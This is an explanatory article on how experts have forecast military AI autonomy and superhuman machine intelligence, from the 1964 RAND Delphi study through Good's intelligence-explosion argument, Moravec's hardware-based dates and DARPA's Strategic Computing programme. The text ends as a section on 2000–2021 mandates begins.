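# Expert forecasts of military AI adoption and of superhuman machine intelligence

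## What is being forecast, and what counts as a forecast

Expert forecasts of military artificial intelligence (AI) are estimates of when armed forces will use machines that act without direct human control. A second group of forecasts concerns when machines will match human intelligence and when they will far exceed it. Both kinds date back to at least 1964, when the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, asked panels of experts about automation and future weapons. Governments, academic survey teams and forecasting tournaments have produced more since then. The two subjects are related, since a general who plans for drones that choose their own targets is making assumptions about what machines will be able to do. Published dates for what looks like the same event can differ by decades, and much of the difference comes from wording.

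### Remote control, automation and autonomy

Under remote control, a person operates the machine from elsewhere and decides when it fires. In *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Scharre and Horowitz (2015) described the "drones" in the headlines this way, and noted that they have little automation. Much of the drone war in Ukraine still works like this. In *Defining Autonomy*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, Bondar and Mande count three to six people behind each small attack drone in a typical Ukrainian or Russian strike. One flies it, another watches the sensor and jamming feeds, an engineer prepares the explosive, and a commander decides whether to attack. An army can therefore use hundreds of thousands of drones a month with very little autonomy.

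Automation means that a machine carries out steps its makers fixed beforehand, as an autopilot does when it holds a set altitude. Autonomy is a system's ability to perform a function, such as navigating or selecting a target, without a human controlling it at that moment. There is no sharp line between the two, but people tend to reserve "autonomy" for functions in which the machine has to work out what to do from what it senses. A system can be autonomous in one function and not in another. In Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian raid on Russian airfields in June 2025, the drones could correct their own flight after losing the radio link, but operators picked the final targets on their screens. This example comes from Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 essay on how loosely people use these terms.

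Analysts also sort weapons by where the human stands in the "loop" of finding a target, deciding and firing. With a human *in* the loop, the weapon strikes only after a person has chosen or approved the target. With a human *on* the loop, it can fire without approval, but a person watches and can stop further firing. The usual reason for accepting this, according to Popular Science's *Think Tank Publishes Report On Tanks That Think*, a summary of Scharre and Horowitz, is that some weapons are useless unless they fire faster than a human can react. With a human *out of* the loop, the machine selects targets and applies force "without any human input or interaction", according to a definition cited in DiNapoli's *The End of the Loop* (2026).

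American policy divides the same range differently. Under the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, a weapon system is autonomous if, once activated, it can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous system attacks only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Human-in-the-loop weapons roughly match the semi-autonomous class. Human-on-the-loop weapons are closest to the directive's "operator-supervised" weapons, which count as autonomous.

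This policy does not require a human in the loop, as Horowitz (2025) pointed out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, although many people believe it does. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and, apart from exceptions such as supervised defences for bases and ships, approval by senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Forecasters who expect autonomous weapons to wait until an American ban is repealed are therefore mistaken, because there is no such ban.

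If the directive's definition is read literally, some forecasts had also already come true when they were made. The Israeli Harpy, a drone that finds and destroys enemy radars, could do so by itself from the early 1990s, and Just Security's essay treats it as arguably an autonomous weapon. By contrast, Bondar and Mande write in one passage that nobody has yet fielded true end-to-end autonomy aboard a drone, but in another that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine. The Russian drone, the V2U, can reportedly find, select and attack targets without an operator, but the claim rests largely on Ukrainian intelligence.

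A forecast about autonomous weapons has to specify whether it covers what the weapons can do or what operators let them do in practice. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as able to run a whole mission with a supervisor on the loop, but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision on each attack. The drone is therefore autonomous by capability but semi-autonomous in practice. The definition may also change, because a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that.

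### Four meanings of "adopted"

Adoption is the whole path from demonstration through purchase and fielding to routine use at scale. These stages can be years apart, as they were for the Predator, an American reconnaissance drone that later carried missiles. It first flew in 1994 and was used for surveillance of the war in Bosnia in 1995, while still a demonstration project. Regular production followed in 1997. The Predator made its first missile strikes in Afghanistan in 2001, but the Air Force did not formally declare it ready for operations until 2005. Large fleets on round-the-clock patrol over Iraq and Afghanistan came in the later 2000s.

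So a forecaster who wrote in 1994 that the United States would "adopt" such an aircraft by 2000 would have been right if the word meant demonstration or purchase, but not if it meant routine use at scale. Fielding is harder to judge. The Department of Defense now defines it as making a weapon available for operational use, rather than for tests, exercises or experiments, however the weapon was bought. The definition expressly includes prototypes from technology demonstrations, so the Predators in Bosnia would have met it two years before regular production began if they had carried weapons. A crew on the ground flew the aircraft at every stage, so the Predator is a case of platform adoption with hardly any autonomy.

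"Autonomous ground vehicles adopted by 2030" can mean that a prototype has crossed a test range, that an army has signed a contract, that one battalion has working vehicles, or that most battalions use them every week. These stages may be reached at different dates, so a forecaster who doesn't specify one can claim success when the earliest is reached.

### Platforms and software

Most forecasts of military autonomy have concerned platforms, meaning aircraft, ground vehicles, vessels, and munitions that circle an area in search of a target. Military AI also includes software that picks objects out of surveillance footage, proposes targets or plans operations, and more recently language models, which generate and analyse text. In 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the American government for Congress, studied ten military AI projects, some for platforms and some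 for software, out of more than 300 that the Pentagon has under way, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some of the ten were at an early stage. The number of projects does not show how many military units use the results.

Software can pass through the stages in a different order. Delta, which Ukrainian forces use to share a live map of the battlefield and coordinate their drones, began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers drew for soldiers in the Donbas. It gained applications one after another as units asked for them. In the United States, the Maven Smart System, which supports intelligence work and targeting, became a "program of record" in March 2026, giving it an established place in the Pentagon's plans and budgets. Bondar and Mande describe it as software that people actually use, in contrast to the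 grand integrating concepts around it. Dating adoption by the formal decision therefore gives a later date than dating it by use.

Directive 3000.09 leaves out unarmed platforms, cyber capabilities and systems that are not weapons. Bondar and Mande want the definition to include any software that selects targets and directs weapons at them. If the Pentagon agreed, the number of American systems counted as autonomous weapons could rise immediately without any new machines being built, and forecasts written under the old definition would need to be reinterpreted. Language models are an unsettled case. In February 2026 the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic fell out, partly over the use of Anthropic's model Claude in fully autonomous weapons. According to Just Security's essay, AI agents that plan and carry out several steps of an operation do not fit clearly into the present categories.

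### Thresholds of machine intelligence

The lowest threshold is performing a single task, such as translating a text or assembling a toy from instructions. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), a poll of 2,778 AI researchers, counts a task as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system for it in less than a year if it chose to.

High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is a much higher threshold. The survey defines it as the point at which unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The question includes the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption." An HLMI date is therefore an estimate of when such machines could exist, even if no army has bought one. Forecasts of fielded weapons concern adoption, so their dates are not directly comparable with HLMI dates.

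Full automation of labour (FAOL) is the point at which, for any occupation, machines could be built to do the work better and more cheaply than people. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task can presumably do every occupation, and FAOL should arrive no later than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Yet the researchers' pooled answers give a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of FAOL by 2116. Different respondents answered the two questions, but chance differences between the groups are unlikely to explain a 69-year gap. Expert forecasts this far ahead depend heavily on how the question describes the event.

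Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs at about human level across all or nearly all intellectual domains. There is no agreed test for it. Some definitions leave out physical work, and definitions differ on whether to compare the AI with an average adult or a leading professional, so a forecast date for AGI means little without the forecaster's definition.

Superhuman machine intelligence, which many writers call artificial superintelligence (ASI), is AI well above human level across all domains. The survey describes it as machines "vastly better than humans at all professions", but counts machines as better if they are either vastly more capable or vastly cheaper, so a machine with human-level skill would qualify if it cost very little.

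American officials have recently used "super intelligence" and "superintelligence" without forecasting superhuman machines, so the words alone do not identify a forecast. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order that tells federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" in official communications, as reported in Yeni Şafak's *Trump orders federal use of 'super intelligence' over 'AI'*. The order gives the new term the existing legal definition of ordinary AI, which Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* quotes. A day later Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth listed "superintelligence" among the things that have already made cheap precision weapons common, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*.

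### Forecasts, targets, mandates and scenarios

A forecast is a claim about what will happen, preferably with a date and a probability. A target is a date or quantity that an authority has set itself. Reporting can easily blur the two, as it did with Hegseth's speech of 30 September 2026. He announced an Autonomous Warfare Command for drones and robotic systems, and the headline said the Pentagon was creating it. But his memorandum of the same day directed the department to establish a *pathway* to the command by 1 October 2027, and in October National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* still called the command a concept. On 2 December, Vincent (2026) reported new internal deadlines in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The Army has also directed faster fielding of autonomous combat vehicles,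 artillery and breaching systems by fiscal year 2028. An official may choose such a date to speed up the work, so it may not be the date the official expects.

A legal mandate goes further than a target because a legislature has ordered the result. The closest thing to one here is a section of the Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill that would authorise a robotics command with its own budget line. In October 2026 it was still a proposal, found only in the Senate's version. Lesser instruments, such as memos, are less binding. When the GAO asked ten officials about their AI projects, four answered that their requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's own tenets for responsible AI, which date from a 2021 memo. The director of the review told KJZZ that a memo is not a department instruction. Targets and mandates are evidence of what an institution wants, and they can change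 what happens, but a forecaster still has to ask how often such institutions deliver on time.

Scenarios describe courses that events might take. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls it plausible that AI progress up to 2030 will slow or plateau, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically. Its summary attaches no probabilities to these scenarios, which together cover nearly everything that could happen. The statement helps planners prepare, but it cannot be scored for accuracy because no outcome would show it to be wrong.

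A conditional forecast applies only if something else happens first. An example is "If AGI arrives before 2100, the median year is 2050", and readers often overlook the condition. If the forecaster gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100, her probability of AGI by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. Her unconditional median is later, in the year when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, because 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. In the AI Impacts survey, respondents forecast superintelligence on the assumption that HLMI exists. Their median answers were a 10% chance of vastly superhuman machines within two years of HLMI and a 60% chance within thirty. Converting those answers to calendar dates requires a separate forecast of when HLMI will arrive.

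### One person's median and a panel's

A careful forecaster gives a spread of years. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 10% chance that HLMI arrives by 2032, a 50% chance by 2045 and a 90% chance by 2090. These are her 10%, 50% and 90% years, and the 50% year is her median. Her 10% year is 13 years before the median, while her 90% year is 45 years after it. A headline that gives only 2045 omits this uneven spread, and a defence ministry might care more about 2032.

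AI Impacts asked half of its respondents the question in this form and asked the other half how probable HLMI is within 10, 20 and 40 years.

A panel's median differs from an individual's and can be calculated in more than one way. Suppose three experts have medians of 2035, 2045 and 2080. One can take the middle of these, 2045, or average the experts' probabilities for each year. If the three give 80%, 50% and 10% to HLMI by 2045, the average is about 47%, so the panel's 50% year falls somewhat after 2045. AI Impacts uses the second method, fitting a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaging the curves. With either method, a panel's median can be 2045 even if hardly any of its members expect HLMI around then. RAND's early panels used the Delphi method, in which experts answer an anonymous questionnaire over several rounds and see the group's answers between rounds. Other forecasters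 use no panel and instead extend a measured trend, such as the trend in the length of tasks AI systems can complete, measured by how long the tasks take skilled humans.

### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events occur. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of a hundred events an 80% chance, about eighty of them will happen. A single miss at 80% is only weak evidence of poor calibration.

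The Brier score, after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, puts a price on each forecast. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome:

(p − o)²

Here *p* is the forecast probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave an event 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. One who said 50% scores 0.25 either way. Over many events that happen 80% of the time, saying 80% gives an average score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16, which is better than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. Some scorers add the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles all these numbers, so scores from different tournaments can be compared only once the formula behind each is known.

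Squared-error scoring gives forecasters a reason to state the probability they believe. If the true chance of an event is *q*, a stated probability *p* has an expected squared error of (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecaster can't change the second term, and the first is zero only when *p* equals *q*, so overstating or understating confidence makes the expected score worse. The score also rewards the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones, which calibration doesn't measure. A forecaster who answers every question with the long-run average can be perfectly calibrated without this ability, but an equally well-calibrated forecaster who has it will score better.

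Scoring forecasts requires events whose dates have passed and whose outcomes a referee can judge. The forecast "At least one American battalion will operate armed ground robots in 2028" can be scored in 2029 if the question defines "operate". Nobody can yet score a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047, and even in 2048 it would be only one event, too little to judge anyone's calibration. Confidence in long-range forecasters therefore has to rest on their record with nearer questions and on the untested assumption that skill at forecasting two years ahead carries over to twenty.

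## The first dates for robot weapons and thinking machines, 1964 to 1999

Between June 1963 and January 1964, RAND asked experts to estimate when future weapons and automation would arrive, as part of a single exercise. Gordon and Helmer (1964) explained in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* that governments already relied on intuition to plan ten to fifty years ahead, so it made sense to collect intuition systematically from people who knew the subject. They set up six panels, on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapon systems.

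About 150 people were invited, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Of these, 42 worked for RAND or advised it. The others included the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke, the physicist Dennis Gabor and the mathematician Richard Hamming. The largest professional groups were engineers (20), physical scientists (17) and mathematicians or logicians (14). Only one respondent was a military officer.

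### Four rounds of questions

Gordon and Helmer used the Delphi method. They sent four questionnaires to each panel, about two months apart, and received an average of 14.5 replies to each.

The organisers asked open questions in the first round. The science panel, for example, had to list breakthroughs that were urgently needed and feasible within fifty years, and the organisers edited the replies into 49 items. In the second round, each member divided the probability of each item among periods running out to "later than 2013". The organisers used each answer to work out the year by which that member gave the item a 50% chance. They then took the median of those years and the two quartiles, which mark off the middle half of the panel.

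The panel's answers to ten of the 49 items were already close together. In the third round the organisers announced this consensus and invited objections. They chose 17 of the other items for further work, reworded some, and asked by what year the chance of each would reach 50% and by what year 90%. Anyone whose 50% year fell outside the majority's range had to say why. In the fourth round the organisers showed the panel the majority's date next to the minority's reasons and asked for both years again.

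One automation item and its forecasts changed considerably between rounds. The second-round item was about computing machines "becoming the most significant intelligence on earth", and at least a quarter of the answers were "never". For the third round, Gordon and Helmer replaced this with a machine that could comprehend standard IQ tests and score above 150. The median answer was 1995, with the middle half between 1985 and 2025. In the last round, they added that "comprehend" meant only the ability to respond to questions printed in English, possibly with diagrams. The median moved to 1990, and the middle half narrowed to 1984 to 2000.

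The wording of the event changed while the panel appeared to be reaching agreement. The original wording is close to superhuman machine intelligence, while the final wording describes a machine that is good at one kind of test. The 1990 date is for the final wording, so it is a mistake to cite it as the 1964 forecast for superhuman machines.

The weapons panel proposed 58 developments and discarded 26 as infeasible or ineffective. It dated most of the remaining 32 twice, first assuming that existing policy continued and then assuming a crash programme. For more than half of the weapons, the panel expected a crash programme to cut the wait by at least half. In the final round, each member gave a single date that allowed for the chance of such a programme. The answers spread out again, and precision, measured as the inverse of the quartile range, fell by 30% in the median case. A good part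 of the uncertainty about future weapons therefore came from not knowing what governments would decide to fund.

### Which of the 1964 forecasts came true

The table gives the final medians for developments that bear on automation or on unmanned military systems.

| Development | Median year | Middle half of answers | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmanned inspection and destruction of satellites | 1967 | 1967–1970 | The Soviet Union intercepted one satellite with another in 1968 |
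| Global satellite communications | 1968 | 1967–1970 | The Intelsat network reached global coverage in 1969 |
| Air traffic control that tracks all aircraft | 1974 | 1970–1977 | American centres tracked airliners by computer by the mid-1970s, though not every light aircraft |
| Widespread automatic decision-making in management and national planning | 1979 | 1977–1997 | Common in stock control and consumer credit, but not in national planning |
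| Machine that scores above 150 on IQ tests | 1990 | 1984–2000 | No machine could take such a test in its general form until the 2020s |
| Direct link between brain and computer that extends intelligence | 2010 (automation panel), 2020 (science panel) | 1985–2600, 1990–never | Experimental implants restore lost functions but do not extend intelligence |

Machines became able to read an English question with a diagram and answer it when language models began accepting images, such as GPT-4 in 2023. That was 33 years after the panel's median forecast and 23 years after the latest date in the middle half of its forecasts. It is harder to determine whether a given model scores above 150. Only about one person in 2,300 does, so test-makers have few people to calibrate against, and the questions may have been in a model's training data.

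Gordon and Helmer listed the items in the order of their medians, so the remaining dates can be narrowed to a range. The automation panel expected office automation to displace a quarter of the workforce between 1974 and 1979. American unemployment in 1979 was below 6%, and office employment had grown. The panel expected automatic translation with correct grammar by 1979. Computers did translate technical texts in the 1970s, but fluent translation came only with the neural systems of the mid-2010s. The panel also expected robots for refuse collection, housework and sewer inspection to come into widespread use between 1979 and 1990. The first robot vacuum cleaner to sell in large numbers appeared in 2002. In the last round, the organisers circulated a minority opinion that general pattern recognition, on which many of the late items depended, would be solved within twenty years, by 1984.

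The forecast weapon closest to a robot soldier was an "automated tactical capability", which the panel illustrated with battlefield computers, robot sentries and television surveillance. In their sketch of 1984, Gordon and Helmer described ground forces as highly automated in this sense. Television surveillance was in use in Vietnam within a few years, and the American army's computer for directing artillery entered service around 1980. Armed robot sentries took much longer, and South Korea was still testing them on its northern border in 2010. The forecast was therefore too late for surveillance, about right for computers and too early for sentries.

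The same sketch included effective ground-launched defences against intercontinental missiles by 1984. The United States opened a site for this kind of defence in North Dakota in 1975 but closed it within months. The sketch also listed various directed-energy weapons as available, but the American navy did not put a laser weapon on a deployed ship until 2014.

Secrecy handicapped the weapons panel, because members who knew about classified projects could not mention them and the others did not know what was already under way. The organisers thought a classified version would have produced better dates. For example, the panel put the use of dolphins or porpoises to look for submarines thirtieth of 32, later than the manipulation of weather for military purposes. According to *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (Bauman, 2020), several armed forces were already training marine mammals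 for mine detection in 1964.

In that short retrospective for RAND, Bauman found that many of the predictions had come true, including artificial organs, automated translation and the loss of some jobs to robots. But she counted a prediction as correct if the thing existed by 2020. A translator forecast for the 1970s therefore counts as a success even if it arrived forty years later, too late to be useful to a planner who had budgeted for the original date.

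The best forecasts were about satellites, because the space panel was to some extent reporting a schedule. Gordon and Helmer noted that the panel's answers for the following fifteen years were remarkably close together, and attributed this to the firm timetable its members expected to keep. Beyond that timetable, the panel did no better than anyone else. The 1984 sketch, for example, includes a permanent base on the Moon.

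The study also found that uncertainty grew in proportion to how far ahead the panel was forecasting. For items with medians up to 2020, the gap between the quartiles was on average about as long as the time until the median, which fell a third of the way through the gap. When the median was *x* years ahead, the middle half of answers therefore ran from about 2*x*/3 to 5*x*/3 years ahead. A median of 2000, then 36 years away, went with a range of roughly 1988 to 2024. For the IQ machine, whose median was 26 years away, the rule gives a range of 1981 to 2007. The panel's actual range was narrower, and the machine did not arrive within even the wider one.

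### The case for and against Delphi

Gordon and Helmer acknowledged several weaknesses in their experiment, including unstable panel membership. In the automation panel, 15% of participants answered all four questionnaires and 42% answered only one. Between the first and last estimates, the quartile range shrank to about five-eighths of its original width in the median case (73% for automation, 61% for weapons). Because both the participants and the questions changed, nobody could say how much of this narrowing came from experts persuading one another. Gordon and Helmer also admitted that they had asked for a single date for things that happen gradually and had given too little room to minority views.

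One panelist pointed out that publishing a forecast may change the chance of the event. Suppose an enemy breakthrough has an 80% chance if nobody mentions it, but higher published forecasts lower that chance by prompting countermeasures. Let the chance after publishing a forecast *x* be f(*x*) = 0.8 − 0.6*x*. Publishing 80% makes the true chance 32%, so the forecast is wrong. Publishing 50% makes the true chance 50%, so the forecast is correct. Gordon and Helmer showed that a self-defeating forecast always has exactly one value that remains correct after publication, and a self-fulfilling forecast has at least one. Honest forecasting is therefore logically possible, though a respondent may prefer to give the answer that will do the most good.

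Experimental support for Delphi came five years later. Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, reported ten experiments in which students at the University of California, Los Angeles estimated facts of the kind found in an almanac. Fourteen groups of 11 to 30 people gave about 13,000 answers to some 350 questions. The experimenters knew the correct answers, so they could measure the error directly. More often than not, anonymous feedback between rounds made the group's estimate more accurate, while face-to-face discussion made it less accurate. Dalkey blamed the loss of accuracy in discussion on the influence of whoever talks most, time spent on other matters, and pressure to conform.

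A simple argument also supports using a group's median, without any experiment. If everyone has guessed too low, the median is still closer to the truth than the lower half of the guesses. If the truth lies within the range of guesses, the median is generally closer to it than more than half of them are. Someone who cannot tell which expert is best therefore does at least as well with the median as with an expert picked at random. This is a weak guarantee, as Dalkey said, because a median can be closer to the truth than most of the panel's guesses and still be decades off.

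The results about almanac facts may not carry over to forecasts of robot weapons. The students had some relevant knowledge that a group could pool, but nobody in 1964 had comparable knowledge about the software that would pass an IQ test. Dalkey divided the inputs to decisions into knowledge, opinion and speculation, and he placed long-range forecasting under opinion "and possibly worse". His experiments make it more credible that Delphi improves opinion, but he said it was hard to know what use a decision-maker would have for refined speculation.

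By the mid-1970s hundreds of Delphi studies had appeared, and the US Air Force paid RAND to assess the technique. In *Delphi Assessment*, Sackman (1974) reviewed about 150 of these studies and compared the usual procedure with professional standards for questionnaires and for experiments on people. He found vague questions, snap answers to complicated issues, and no reproducible way of deciding who counted as an expert. Experts' and laymen's answers were often indistinguishable. He considered the apparent consensus "manipulated group suggestion", because respondents who see the majority's answer feel drawn to it whether or not it is right. He wanted institutions, companies and governments to drop conventional Delphi until somebody had validated it.

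Sackman's charge of group suggestion is only partly fair. In Dalkey's experiments, feedback did pull people towards the group, but it moved them towards the truth more often than away from it. Sackman also conceded that he had not surveyed all the literature on applications, and that he had suggested but not proved that most Delphi results were unreliable. His stronger argument is that a forecast's accuracy is suspect until someone checks it against independent evidence. In 1974 most of the long-range forecasts could not yet be checked. Half a century later, the automation panel's record on machine intelligence supports him.

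### What AI researchers said in the early 1970s

The 1964 panels included engineers and mathematicians but no recognisable group of AI researchers, who were then few. Donald Michie, who had founded Britain's main AI group at Edinburgh, later asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence how long it would take to build a computing system with adult human-level intelligence. He reported their answers in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (1973). Hardly any chose five or ten years. The rest divided fairly evenly between twenty years, fifty years and more than fifty, so the median answer was about fifty years, or 2022.

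Researchers in the field were much more cautious than the automation panel had been eight years earlier, although adult human intelligence is a more demanding standard than an IQ test. About half of those who answered a further question thought the risk of intelligent machines taking over human affairs was negligible, and most of the others called it substantial.

In *Forecasting and Assessing the Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Society* (1973), Oscar Firschein and colleagues at the Stanford Research Institute asked AI specialists about particular products and the effects they would have. Forecasts about products are easier to score than forecasts about general intelligence, because a product either comes to market or doesn't, but they are little help in predicting when machines will match people's general abilities.

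### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

None of these panels had an account of how machines would get from human level to something far above it. I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked on codebreaking with Alan Turing during the war, supplied one in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. The argument then takes three steps:

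1. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
2. An ultraintelligent machine would therefore be better than any human at designing machines, and could design machines better than those humans can make.
3. The improved machines could design better ones still, and so on, in an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

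The first step is hard to dispute, and the second follows from the definition. Good assumed more than he needed to, because a machine that was better than humans only at designing intelligent machines could start the same process, even if it was bad at everything else.

Good's conclusion depends most on the third step, because each machine could improve on the last without the improvements adding up to very much. Suppose the first redesign raises a machine's ability by 10 points on some scale, and each later redesign achieves half the gain of the one before. The gains are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and their total never exceeds 20 points. If each gain is instead as large as the one before, ability grows without limit, and it could do so quickly if redesigns also come faster and faster. Good's premises don't establish which case is the real one, and later models of takeoff are largely attempts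 to measure how the gains change from one redesign to the next.

The redesigned machine also has to be built and tested. Even a brilliant processor design has to be manufactured in a factory, and no amount of intelligence can eliminate the time that takes. This objection affects the speed of the explosion more than its possibility, and it is weaker for software improvements.

Good also thought it more probable than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did. One miss at slightly over 50% counts little against him, and it doesn't affect his argument, whose three steps don't include a date for the first machine.

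### Dates from the price of computing

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, looked for the missing date in the falling price of computing. The calculation has three inputs: the operations per second that match a human brain (*B*), the operations per second that a given sum buys today (*C*), and the time that computing per dollar takes to double (*d*). The crossing year is then

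start year + *d* × log₂(*B*/*C*)

Moravec began his estimate of *B* with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. The retina detects edges and movement, and he knew from his own work on robot vision that a computer needs roughly a billion operations per second to do the same job. He scaled this up to the whole brain in *Mind Children* (1988) and got about ten trillion (10¹³) operations per second. He also estimated that the computing power a given sum of money buys grows a thousandfold every twenty years, which means it doubles every two years.

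A personal computer costing around $1,000 in the mid-1980s performed very roughly a million (10⁶) operations per second. To reach 10¹³, it had to become 10⁷ times faster, which takes about 23 doublings, or 46 years at two years per doubling. That gives a date in the early 2030s. Moravec's own dates were 2030 for a $1,000 computer and before 2010 for a $10 million supercomputer.

The date is not very sensitive to the estimate of the brain's computing power. If *B* is wrong by a factor of ten, the crossing moves by 3.3 doublings, or less than seven years. The growth rate matters more. With a doubling every 18 months instead of every two years, the same calculation gives 2020. In *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?* (1998), Moravec raised his estimate of the brain to 10¹⁴ operations per second, but brought the date for cheap machines forward to the 2020s because computing had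 been improving faster.

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, counted connections between nerve cells instead. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he multiplied 100 billion nerve cells by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection. The result was 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, 2,000 times Moravec's 1988 figure. He still expected $1,000 to buy that much computing by about 2020 because he assumed that growth would keep accelerating.

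Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, relied on the same trend without calculating a crossing point. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) he wrote that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He allowed for several routes, including networks that become intelligent as a whole and close links between people and computers. Most of the routes depended on better hardware. The thirty years ended in 2023 without a superhuman machine, but the 2030 limit has not yet passed.

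Moravec's hardware dates held up well. In 2003 Virginia Tech joined 1,100 Apple computers into a machine that performed ten trillion operations per second and cost about $5 million. By 2017 a graphics card for less than $1,000 could match that speed, though at lower precision. Kurzweil was too optimistic, since a card of about that price in 2020 performed tens of trillions of ordinary arithmetic operations per second, hundreds of times fewer than he had forecast.

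But the Virginia Tech machine was no more intelligent than the Apple computers it was made of, because nobody had a program to make it so. This is the standard objection to dates drawn from hardware. Enough computing power may be necessary for human-level intelligence but not sufficient, and the trend in computing prices doesn't show when somebody will write the software. Moravec himself had pointed out that it was far easier to program computers to play draughts or pass intelligence tests at an adult level than to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old.

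Moravec answered that slow hardware had held software back. For decades AI researchers had used machines that ran about a million instructions per second, by his estimate far too few to do what even a small animal's brain does, so their failures were weak evidence of what better machines would allow. The success of large neural networks after 2012, which use old ideas on much more powerful hardware, gives his answer considerable support. But it doesn't justify the early method of dating, which assumed that intelligent machines would arrive at roughly the same time as sufficiently fast ones. Forecasters who revived the approach in 2020 added the computing needed to train a system, which Moravec's crossing year leaves out.

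### Strategic Computing, 1983 to 1993

In October 1983 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon agency that funds speculative military technology, published a plan for machine intelligence called *Strategic Computing*. It proposed to advance chips, computer design and AI software together, and to drive that work with three demanding applications, one for each of the main services. DARPA spent about $1 billion on the programme over ten years, according to Alex Roland and Philip Shiman's 2002 history. The plan included a schedule of milestones, but these were targets DARPA chose to speed up research rather than forecasts by its researchers.

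The army's application was an autonomous land vehicle, an eight-wheeled box full of computers that Martin Marietta built in Colorado. The schedule called for it to follow a road in 1985, avoid obstacles in 1986, then travel cross-country, and by the early 1990s handle a mixture of roads and open country. It met the first milestone in 1985, when it drove itself along about a kilometre of road at a walking pace. Over the next two years it went further and faster on roads. In 1987 it crossed some 600 metres of rough ground at about three kilometres an hour, steering around rocks and gullies. DARPA ended work on the vehicle soon afterwards. Shadows and changes of light confused its vision system, and there was no prospect of the reconnaissance vehicle the army wanted.

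The plan included a "pilot's associate" for the air force, software that would watch the aircraft's systems, assess threats and suggest tactics to a fighter pilot. Two teams, led by Lockheed and McDonnell Douglas, produced versions that worked in simulators. No fighter squadron received one, although the research contributed to later cockpit design and to a similar project for army helicopters.

The navy's battle management system came closest to adoption. At the Pacific Fleet's headquarters in Hawaii, an expert system (a program that applies rules obtained from human specialists) helped staff choose replacements for ships that had dropped out of operations. This was useful office work, but it fell short of managing a battle. Military planning software was more successful in the Gulf crisis of 1990 and 1991, when a DARPA-funded tool for scheduling transport helped move American forces to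 Saudi Arabia.

The applications that worked were software for people at desks, and the one that had to see and move by itself got no further than a demonstration. Its planners underestimated the difficulty of perception, as the 1964 automation panel had with household robots. People tend to leave perception out of their estimates of difficulty because they find it effortless.

Kurzweil made the most sweeping military forecasts of the period. In *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990), he expected military strategy to change profoundly in the early 1990s as richer countries came to rely on weapons with electronic copilots and automatic pattern recognition. The 1991 Gulf War made guided bombs famous, but they were fewer than one in ten of the bombs and missiles that coalition aircraft used, and people selected the targets. In his 1999 book, he predicted that intelligent unmanned aircraft,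 many of them no bigger than birds, would dominate warfare in 2009, with humans generally far from the fighting. In 2009 the United States still had more than 100,000 troops in Iraq for most of the year and tens of thousands in Afghanistan. The crews of its Predator drones were far from the fighting, as he had predicted, but they flew the aircraft by remote control and fired the missiles themselves.

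## Mandates and roadmaps for unmanned forces, 2000 to 2021

A year after Kurzweil predicted that intelligent unmanned aircraft would dominate warfare in 2009, the US Congress set goals with similar dates. Section 220 of *Public Law 106–398*, the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2001, set a goal for a third of the country's deep-strike aircraft to be unmanned by 2010 and a third of its ground combat vehicles by 2015.

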